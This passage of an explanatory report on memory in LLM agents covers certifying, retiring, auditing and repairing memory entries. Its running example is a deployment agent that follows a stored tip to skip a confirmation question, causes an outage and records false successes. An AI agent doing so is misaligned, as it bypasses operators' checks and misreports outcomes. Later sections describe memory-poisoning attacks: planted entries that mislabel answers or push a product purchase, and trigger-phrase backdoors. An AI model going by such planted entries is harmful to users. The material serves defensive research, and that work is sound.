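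The expected number of checks follows from the average gain in the logarithm of the evidence per check. For a good entry, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a measure of how easily outcomes distinguish the two reliabilities:

KL = 0.95 ln(0.95/0.75) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.25) = 0.225 − 0.080 = 0.144

ln(20) / KL = 2.996 / 0.144 ≈ 21 checked uses

Thirteen successes in a row would be enough, but each failure cancels almost seven of them.

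Whether 0.75 is the right boundary depends on what the agent would do without the entry. If fresh reasoning is correct with probability *a*, takes *m* model calls, and an error is as bad as *L* extra calls, an entry that needs one call is worth using if its reliability exceeds

*r*\* = *a* − (*m* − 1)/*L*

With *a* = 0.80, *m* = 3 and *L* = 40, this gives 0.80 − 2/40 = 0.75. An entry can therefore be slightly less accurate than fresh reasoning and still be worth using.

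In practice nobody knows *a* exactly, and estimating it first weakens the guarantee. In one calculation with δ = 0.05, a program that estimated *a* from 20 runs had a 0.34 probability of trusting an entry that was exactly at the boundary. The probability was 0.25 with 100 runs and still 0.08 with 1,000.

Zhou and colleagues avoid the estimate by comparing the entry's answer with the answer from fresh reasoning on the same task. With the numbers above, the entry scores 2 points if both answers are right, because it saves two calls. It scores 42 if only its own answer is right and −38 if only the fresh answer is right. The program then places imaginary bets on the entry, starting with one unit of money. If the entry is no more useful than fresh reasoning, the bets have no expected profit, and the money grows to 1/δ with probability at most δ.

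One example from the tests follows an entry over its whole lifetime. The questions were of the form "Who lives in the state where this university is located?", and the entry was a table of answers.

1. The entry passed after 33 checks. Both answers were right in 26 of them, and only the entry was right in the other 7.
2. The agent answered 2,982 questions from the entry, all correctly. Fresh reasoning would have been right on about 80% of them.
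3. The researchers then changed the location of many universities, which lowered the entry's reliability from 100% to 37%.
4. Three of the next four checks failed, and the program retired the entry. By then it had given 29 stale answers.
5. A new entry, built from the changed facts, passed after 12 checks and made no errors in the rest of the test.

With either an ExpeL-style or an ACE-style counter, the same entry stayed in use to the end and produced 2,427 stale answers. That total is far above the typical one because this entry was unusually popular.

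Evidence from before a change can mislead the test. In a simulation, a candidate did well in 60 background runs, then became useless before the agent trusted it. The program still trusted it 11% of the time, despite a limit of 5%. With 120 good runs instead of 60, that rose to 23%. The full method therefore restarts a test whenever the program learns that the underlying facts have changed.

### The certification load

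If the facts change often, an entry may become stale before it passes its test. Zhou and colleagues summarise this difficulty in one number, the certification load:

Θ = ν ln(1/δ) / (*p* · KL)

- ν is the rate at which the facts behind an entry change, in changes per task.
- δ is the accepted risk of trusting a bad entry.
- *p* is the share of an entry's uses that the verifier checks.
- KL is the average evidence from one check, as calculated above.

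For an entry relevant to a share π of all tasks, the agent must still reason afresh in a share 1 − *e*<sup>−Θ/π</sup> of them. As δ becomes small, no method that stays within the risk limit can do better in the worst case, where good entries are only just good enough.

Suppose the facts behind an entry change once in 100,000 tasks on average, the verifier checks one use in ten, and an entry needs 21 checks. Then Θ is about 0.002.

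| Share of tasks that need the entry | Tasks until it has 21 checks | Share of its uses that still need fresh reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,200 | 4% |
| 1% | 21,000 | 19% |
| 0.1% | 210,000 | 88% |

In the main experiment, only entries for the 100 most popular kinds of question passed the test. A typical successful entry needed 39 checks, but the other 200 kinds each received only about 7 to 15 over a whole run. For the rarest entries, passing would take twice as many tasks as the facts usually stay true for.

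More checking has a limited benefit. In that experiment, demand for the *i*-th most popular kind of question was proportional to 1/*i*<sup>1.2</sup>. With such demand and a small load, the share of all tasks that need fresh reasoning grows roughly with the sixth root of Θ, so checking every use instead of one in ten would reduce this share by only about a third. For rare entries, an agent has to rely on their sources or on fresh reasoning.

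### How many stale answers the counters gave

The main experiment used 18,000 questions of 300 kinds. Each question takes two to four steps through a database of facts. The researchers changed facts 24 times during a run of 200,000 questions, and the verifier checked 10% of uses. They tested five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

They also used the counting rules of ExpeL and ACE in their own system, with each checked outcome counting as one vote. The results therefore test only the counting rules, not the original systems, where entries are text and votes come from a model.

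When the program received no notice of any change, the counters produced 7.0 to 13.5 times as many stale answers as the certified entries. With Mistral-7B, the counters produced 294 and 298 stale answers per 10,000 questions, compared with 42 for the certified entries. The table gives more detail for Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Stale answers per 10,000 | Correct answers | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
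| No memory | 0 | 37.9% | 3.26 |
| ExpeL-style counter | 967 | 61.3% | 1.75 |
| ACE-style counter | 946 | 61.8% | 1.86 |
| Trust at once, retire by likelihood ratio | 573 | 63.2% | 1.58 |
| Reliability test first, retire by clipped equal votes | 20 | 60.4% | 2.84 |
| Reliability test first, retire by likelihood ratio | 54 | 62.2% | 2.64 |
| Full method, no notice of changes | 72 | 64.3% | 2.55 |
| Full method, notice of every change | 0 | 64.8% | 2.56 |

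Testing entries before trusting them accounts for much of the reduction. Clipped equal votes also did well, partly because the agent answered from memory less often with that method and partly because most stale entries had become wrong more than half the time. To compare the retirement rules alone, Zhou and colleagues applied them to the same 156 stale entries with the same checks. At the end, 50% of these entries were still in use with the ExpeL-style counter, 47% with the ACE-style counter, and 2% with the likelihood-ratio rule. The counters retired an entry after about 4,000 uses on average, and the likelihood-ratio rule did so after 67.

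The risk limit δ does not cap the error rate. Even with the full method, about one in ten answers from trusted entries was wrong, mostly because an entry that is sometimes wrong can still be worth using.

When the program receives notice of a change, it can discard the affected entry. Across the five models, this left no stale answers when every change came with a notice. When only half the changes did, discarding alone left 325 stale answers per 10,000, and adding the likelihood-ratio detector reduced this to 28.

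Storing a method instead of its result was a simpler remedy. When entries recorded the path through the database and the program followed that path again each time, Qwen3-8B gave 95 stale answers per 10,000. It gave 1,290 when entries stored the final answers. Neither setup tested or retired entries. Storing the method works when the steps are easy to repeat, as with a query for the location of a log file.

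The gap was larger on code, where an entry was a program that had solved one of 521 programming tasks. An entry became stale when the researchers revised its task or changed how Python behaves. The counters gave 35 to 73 times as many stale answers as certified entries, depending on the model, with averages of more than 500 and 10 per 10,000, respectively. In 86% of the cases where a certified program became stale, it had never failed before, so a few failures were strong evidence of a change. Certified entries raised accuracy from 76.2% to 85.0%, but background testing raised model calls per task from 1.68 to 1.95.

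The counters did better when the changes were small. Zhou and colleagues ran four of the models on real changes to facts from 1992 to 2016, where a typical year altered about 3% of an entry's answers. The counters gave three times as many stale answers as certified entries, but they were right on 39.1% of questions, compared with 35.6% for certified entries. An entry that is 3% out of date is still far more accurate than fresh reasoning, which was right 17.5% of the time, so waiting for certification lowered overall accuracy. Certification is worthwhile when a stale answer does more damage than an ordinary mistake. For example, a wrong backup program could lose data, whereas a wrong log location might only lead to a second search.

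### When the verifier makes mistakes

All these results rely on an exact verifier, such as a database query or a program's test suite, and on judging each entry by its own answers. A written lesson rarely gives an answer that a verifier can check separately, so it would usually have to be judged by whether the whole task succeeded, and a lucky success would count in its favour. The results are also untested on larger models, which reason better without memory.

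Zhou and colleagues did examine an unreliable verifier by reversing some of its verdicts at random.

| Verdicts reversed | Checks needed, relative to an exact verifier | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 43.6% |
| 5% | 1.9 | 37.0% |
| 10% | 2.6 | 32.8% |
| 20% | 3.7 | about 28% |

The method still trusted few bad entries, but it also trusted far fewer good ones. Correcting the calculation for the known error rate did not help. The counters kept most of their accuracy, but with Qwen3-8B and 20% of verdicts reversed, the ExpeL-style counter trusted 385 bad entries per run, up from 271.

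Language-model judges may be about this unreliable. In *EvoSpatial* (2026), a system that builds up skills and tools for spatial reasoning, the judge agreed with people in 85.3% of cases and gave the same verdict on a second attempt 91.3% of the time. If its errors were random and independent, two yes-or-no verdicts on the same case would match only about 75% of the time (0.853² + 0.147²). Many of its mistakes therefore probably recur, so repeated checks would not average them out. According to Zhou and colleagues, the score inflation reported in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* occurs unless the verifier's errors are independent.

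A program with an unreliable verifier can also restrict how it uses an entry. *MemGuard* (2026) stores the verifier's signals with each entry and treats an uncertain lesson as a warning about what to avoid instead of instructions to follow. This limits the harm from bad instructions, but a mistaken warning can be as hard to correct as any other wrong ban.

### Learned utility scores

A program can rank entries by how useful they have been instead of retiring them outright. *RoMeRL* (2026) learns a utility value for each entry from task results and combines it with similarity during retrieval. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how much the utility counts. The average score over ten passes through three sets of tasks was 0.753, compared with 0.672 without memory. These scores show that the memory helped overall, but they do not measure how quickly an outdated entry's utility falls.

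MemRL, as Zhou and colleagues describe it, keeps a moving average in which recent results count more, so old credit fades, unlike in ExpeL and ACE. If each new result has a weight of 10%, the influence of earlier results halves after about seven uses. But the average is noisy, so retiring entries that fall below a fixed value still involves a trade-off between removing good entries by mistake and removing bad ones late.

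Even with ranking, the program may retrieve a stale entry with low utility if no other entry resembles the task. An entry that falls too far in the ranking also stops producing results, so a few unlucky failures can keep a good entry out of use for a long time. Running some low-ranked entries in the background, as in certification, would produce new results that could raise their ranking.

A skill can also stop being useful because the model no longer needs it. *Beyond Gain* (2026) argues that the decision to retire a skill shouldn't be based on the difference in success with and without it. That difference is zero if a model succeeds on 95% of tasks in both cases, but also if it succeeds on only 20% in both. The program can retire the skill in the first situation, but needs to repair it in the second. The paper therefore bases retirement on the model's success without the skill, and assigns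 separate penalties to retiring a skill that the model still needs and to keeping one that it doesn't. Retiring a needed skill is hard to notice later, because the program no longer retrieves it.

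## Tracing a harmful action to an entry and repairing the store

Counters and statistical tests need many uses of an entry, but one serious failure can be reason enough to examine the store. Suppose that on 3 July the deployment agent deploys version 2.10, follows its tip and skips the confirmation question. The new servers have crashed again, and this time the script also shuts down the old ones, so the shop is offline for 40 minutes. An audit after the fact starts from a harmful action like this and looks for the entries responsible. It has to establish three separate claims:

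1. **Retrieval.** The tip was in the model's context when the agent acted.
2. **Influence.** Without the tip, the agent would have been less likely to skip the question.
3. **Harm.** If the agent had not skipped the question, the outage would not have happened.

The first claim does not imply the second, because the agent might have skipped the question anyway. The second does not imply the third, because an agent that saw the question might have confirmed without reading the list of crashed servers. *Delivered, Not Used* showed that blaming every retrieved entry would usually be wrong.

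### What the log must contain

A minimal record of the July deployment could look like this.

| Field | Content | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Deploy version 2.10 to production" | Influence |
| Entries in context | Identifier and exact text of each, including the tip | Retrieval |
| Origin of each entry | For the tip: written by the agent on 12 May, after deploying version 2.8 | Repair |
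| Rest of the context | System prompt, earlier messages and tool results | Influence |
| Model | Exact version and settings | Influence |
| Action | Deploy script called with --yes | Influence, harm |
| Outcome | Status page three minutes later: no servers running | Harm |
| Write-back | New entry: "Deployed version 2.10: success" | Repair |

The log must include the entry's exact text because the program may have rewritten the entry later. To check the third claim, the auditor also needs the script's source code, which shows whether answering "no" would have stopped the deployment.

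An entry's origin can reveal problems that its wording doesn't show. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that a model's summary of planted text looks like any other summary unless the store records what the model summarised. *MemShield*, by Deshmukh and Das, looks for signs of coordinated attacks in the metadata of entries instead of their content.

Few systems keep such records. Of the 435 works in their survey, Ding and colleagues found only 27 with any way to roll back decisions that rested on a bad entry, and none that reported how often recovery worked or what resources it required. They also ran a pilot test of 15 duties, such as reporting current permissions after a revocation, revealing a conflict and logging a rollback. Three designs that store the raw text of events fulfilled 7 duties each, and a local installation of Mem0 fulfilled 3. A program built around the required records fulfilled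 all 15. Ding and colleagues designed both the test and that program, so the result shows mainly that ordinary text stores have no place for this information. Using other models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to read the store did not help.

### Replaying the decision without an entry

To test influence, an auditor can run the same decision again without the entry. Models often answer differently on repeated attempts, so the comparison needs several replays of each kind:

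effect = share of replays with the entry that end in the action − share without it that do

If the deployment agent skips the question in 18 of 20 replays with the tip and 4 of 20 without it, the tip raises the skip rate by an estimated 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. A single replay without the tip would have had a one-in-five chance of ending in a skip, which would have wrongly suggested that the tip was not the cause.

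The replay has to run on a copy of the system or on logged tool results so that it can't cause a second outage. Logged results work only until the agent takes an action it didn't take in the original run, because the log has no response to that action. They are enough to test whether an entry influenced the agent's actions, but testing whether the new actions cause harm requires a working copy of the system.

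Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, combine replay with a search for entries that fit badly with the rest of the store. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Collect the harmful decisions and the entries retrieved for each. If nobody logged the retrieval, run it again.
2. For each retrieved entry *m*, remove it, replay the decision and compare the results. The harm score *h* is 1 for a harmful result and 0 otherwise, so the influence of *m* is *h*(original) − *h*(replay without *m*). Add up its influence over all the harmful decisions.
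3. Compare each entry in the store with those closest to it in meaning. A small language model estimates how strongly each pair conflicts, *w*, and the anomaly score is the sum of *w* × similarity over these neighbours.
4. Rescale both scores and combine them as 0.6 × influence + 0.4 × anomaly.
5. Remove the entries with the highest totals. The program deletes nothing before this step, so an early deletion can't distort a later replay.

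The anomaly score alone would be unreliable for the deployment agent's store. The two engineers' instructions are similar but contradict each other, so both would look suspicious, although each is right under its own conditions. The tip would look normal because it is consistent with the false record of success.

### How well MemAudit worked

Tan and colleagues tested MemAudit on entries that an attacker planted through ordinary requests. In one task, the entries led the agent to give a wrong answer label whenever a multiple-choice question contained the word "food". In the other, they led a shopping agent to buy a particular brand's product when a user wanted a toothbrush. Planted entries made up 20% of the store in the first task and 15% in the second. The table shows how often the attack still succeeded with GPT-4o after the auditor removed a fixed number of entries.

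| Entries removed | Questions | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 83.3% |
| Random entries | 74.0% | 87.3% |
| Most often retrieved | 67.0% | 69.2% |
| Most in conflict with similar entries | 58.0% | 78.3% |
| Highest influence in replay | 32.0% | 48.3% |
| Highest anomaly score | 46.0% | 47.2% |
| Highest combined score | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The combined score also stopped the attack with GPT-4o mini. With DeepSeek, it stopped the attack for shopping, but the paper reports conflicting results for questions, with 10% in one table and 0% in another for the same setting.

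These results depend heavily on the weight in step 4. With a weight of 0.4 or 0.8 instead of 0.6, attacks on questions still succeeded 34% and 29% of the time with GPT-4o. Tan and colleagues compared the weights on the same tasks they report results for, so a different store may need a different weight. The harm score was also unusually clean, because it checked for the attack's own wrong labels or for a completed purchase of the attacker's product. After a real incident, the auditor may have only a vague user complaint. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a noisy harm signal or missing retrieval logs can make the method rank the wrong entries, and that the method can't help with failures nobody notices.

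MemAudit was much less effective when planted entries made up a larger share of the store. On questions, attack success after the audit with GPT-4o rose from 0% to 60% when the planted share rose from 20% to 25%, and it was 90% when half the entries were planted. In the shopping task, with 24% of entries planted, attack success after the audit was 86.7%, slightly higher than before the audit.

Replaying a decision with one entry removed at a time does not work for entries that support each other. If two planted entries are each enough to cause the harm, removing either one changes nothing, so both get an influence of zero. Their agreement also lowers their anomaly scores. An auditor could replay the decision without every possible group of entries, but five retrieved entries form 31 groups, and other planted entries may replace those removed. In such cases, Tan and colleagues suggest rolling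 back or cleaning the whole store.

An honest mistake can cause the same problem. After the July deployment, the deployment agent has two false records of success, and either might lead it to skip the question even without the tip.

### Forgetting, outvoting and cleaning

Other methods try to weaken or exclude bad entries without first finding the cause of a particular failure. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes DREAM, which gives each entry a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and multiplies the entry's similarity by this weight during retrieval. A suspicious entry gradually loses weight until retrieval no longer returns it. If the suspicion was wrong, this is easier to reverse than a deletion.

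To find suspicious entries, DREAM adds a little random noise to each entry's vector and measures how similar the vector remains to its original and how clearly it still differs from the average of the store. It flags entries that score more than 0.8 standard deviations below the mean. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 21% of entries would be flagged even in a clean store. DREAM partly compensates by slowing the decay of entries that the agent has retrieved for successful tasks. This would protect the deployment agent's tip, because the store records two successes for it.

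The vector represents the request an entry answers. The test does not examine the stored answer or any harm it caused. DREAM may therefore catch planted entries with unusual vectors, but it seems unlikely to catch an ordinary wrong lesson.

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) compares entries by the reasoning they lead to. A rule such as "always prioritize urgent-looking emails" seems harmless until the agent has to judge a fraudulent email. For each retrieved entry, the model works through the task using that entry alone, and the program reduces the reasoning to a chain of linked concepts. It excludes entries whose chains differ too much from the others and saves those chains as lessons. If a later plan resembles a saved chain, the agent has to revise the plan.

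This method assumes that most of the retrieved entries are sound. If most are stale, it fails in the same way as the consistency filter in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, and it also records the correct reasoning from the current entry as a mistake to avoid. When only one entry is retrieved, there is nothing to compare it with, and the version of A-MemGuard tested in *MemForm* (2026) skips the check.

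Liu and colleagues compared both methods with a simpler one, in which a model removes manipulative or incoherent passages from the retrieved text before the agent reads it. The table shows results for an agent that runs on GPT-5.4 mini and answers questions about hospital records. The attacker either planted entries through ordinary requests, as in the tests of MemAudit, or planted entries that a hidden trigger phrase activates. Accuracy is measured on harmless requests, so a fall suggests that the defence deprived the agent of useful memory.

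| Defence | Ordinary requests: attack success | Accuracy | Trigger phrase: attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 69.5% | 100.0% | 70.8% |
| Model cleans retrieved text | 72.7% | 58.3% | 100.0% | 79.7% |
| A-MemGuard | 14.4% | 58.3% | 65.2% | 73.9% |
| DREAM | 1.6% | 77.0% | 2.1% | 85.0% |

A-MemGuard removed most of the harm caused by entries planted through ordinary requests, but it lowered accuracy by 11 points. Cleaning the text lowered accuracy by the same amount and removed far less harm. DREAM did best on every measure in this comparison and took less than half as long as A-MemGuard.

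DREAM lost its advantage on general-knowledge questions with a different retrieval model. All three defences cut the success of trigger attacks from 88.8% to 2–3%, but DREAM's accuracy was 36.5%, compared with about 47% for the other two, so its forgetting seems to have removed more useful memory here. It also used different settings for each agent, and a poor choice could nearly halve accuracy on these questions. Wei and colleagues reported much better results for A-MemGuard on a hospital records agent, where it cut attack success by more than 97%. Part of the gap may come from how each team ran the method.

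This comparison did not include MemAudit. Tan and colleagues did not report accuracy on tasks unaffected by the attack, so it is unknown how much useful memory their method removes.

### Repairing what followed from the entry

Once the auditor has identified the tip, they need to revoke it, correct the two false records of success, and check any entry that the agent derived from those records. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) notes that an audit in the style of MemAudit neither corrects nor checks derived entries or the later steps of a failed run. It proposes following recorded dependencies to repair both the store and the run.

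Restoring a copy of the whole store from before 12 May would remove the tip and everything derived from it, but also the record of the upgrade to PostgreSQL 16 and every sound lesson since. Reconstructing what the store would contain if the agent had never written the tip is more precise but far more work. *MemTrace* (2026) estimates that repairing one early entry this way could mean replaying hundreds of later interactions.

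Restoring the store does not undo actions outside it, such as a payment or an email. Recovery can also cause new harm. Ding and colleagues describe agents that resume from a restored copy and repeat an earlier request in slightly different words, so the receiving service treats it as new and makes the same payment twice. The log therefore has to show which actions the agent has already completed.

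### Checking entries after every run

An audit can take place before an outage. *MemoSync* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) describes a system for programmers that reviews the entries in the model's context after every run. A separate branch of the conversation compares each entry with the full exchange and gives it one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example from the July deployment |
|---|---|---|
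| Violated | The agent did not follow the entry | "Never skip the confirmation question" |
| Shaped | The entry changed what the agent did | "Skip it with the --yes option" |
| Not applicable | Nothing in the run called for the entry | "Nightly backups start at 02:00" |
| No visible effect | The entry was relevant but left no trace in the run | "Check the release notes before deploying" |

The interface marks verdicts from this review as "audit-found" and those based on the agent's own citations as "self-reported". In one example, a project has a rule to store prices as whole cents, but the agent charges 12.5 for an order of $12.50. The review marks the rule as violated and links to the line that violates it, although the agent never cited the rule. The programmer can then make the rule mandatory for the next run.

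A verdict of "shaped" means that a model judged, from reading the run and without a replay, that the entry influenced the run. This doesn't establish harm, because a harmful entry that the agent followed correctly gets the same verdict as a useful one. Likewise, a verdict of "violated" can be a good result if the entry was wrong.

Before building MemoSync, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 12 programmers, and 11 could not tell whether their agent had used, ignored or misapplied a given memory entry. They then had 132 people build two web applications with a coding agent, using MemoSync, fully automatic memory or a shared text file.

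| Measure | MemoSync | Automatic memory | Text file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score | 59.8% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
| Error in judging how far entries were applied (ratings from 1 to 5) | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Times participants inspected memory | 70.3 | 7.3 | 8.7 |

Participants reported no greater workload with MemoSync despite the extra inspection. The verdicts probably help explain why they could better judge how the agent had applied its entries. The verdicts are less likely to explain the higher task scores, because MemoSync also let people approve new entries and choose which ones the agent would read, and scores were already higher with MemoSync in the first session. The study did not measure how often the verdicts were right.

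Nine programmers also used MemoSync on their own projects for a week. After a break to write a paper, one found that the review had flagged an ignored entry, which they said they would otherwise have missed. Several wanted fewer requests for confirmation.

### What current products let users inspect and undo

In 2026, Ding and colleagues summarised the official documentation of several products. ChatGPT's users can view, change and delete saved memories, switch memory off, or use temporary chats. Deleting a saved memory leaves the chat it came from and any copies in files and connected apps, which the user has to handle separately. Users of Microsoft's Copilot can ask what it remembers, correct or remove entries, and disable memory, within limits set by their organisation. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, keeps memory in text files that users can edit, and a file's location shows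 whether it applies to one project or to all of a user's work.

These controls suit a user who already knows which entry is wrong. Ding and colleagues found that public interfaces rarely show which entries the product derived from others, which permissions applied when it wrote them, or which outside actions an entry influenced. Finding the faulty entry can also take a lot of work. Zhang and colleagues interviewed a programmer who opened the memory list of OpenAI's Codex and found more than a thousand lines. In an audit that Ding and colleagues cite, the system had created 96% of 2,050 stored memories without the user's authorisation.

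Developers can add rollback themselves. *How to Prevent AI Memory Poisoning*, an article by Vectorize, which sells memory software, says that the security organisation OWASP released a tool in mid-2026 that screens an agent's memory reads and writes and can restore an earlier snapshot.
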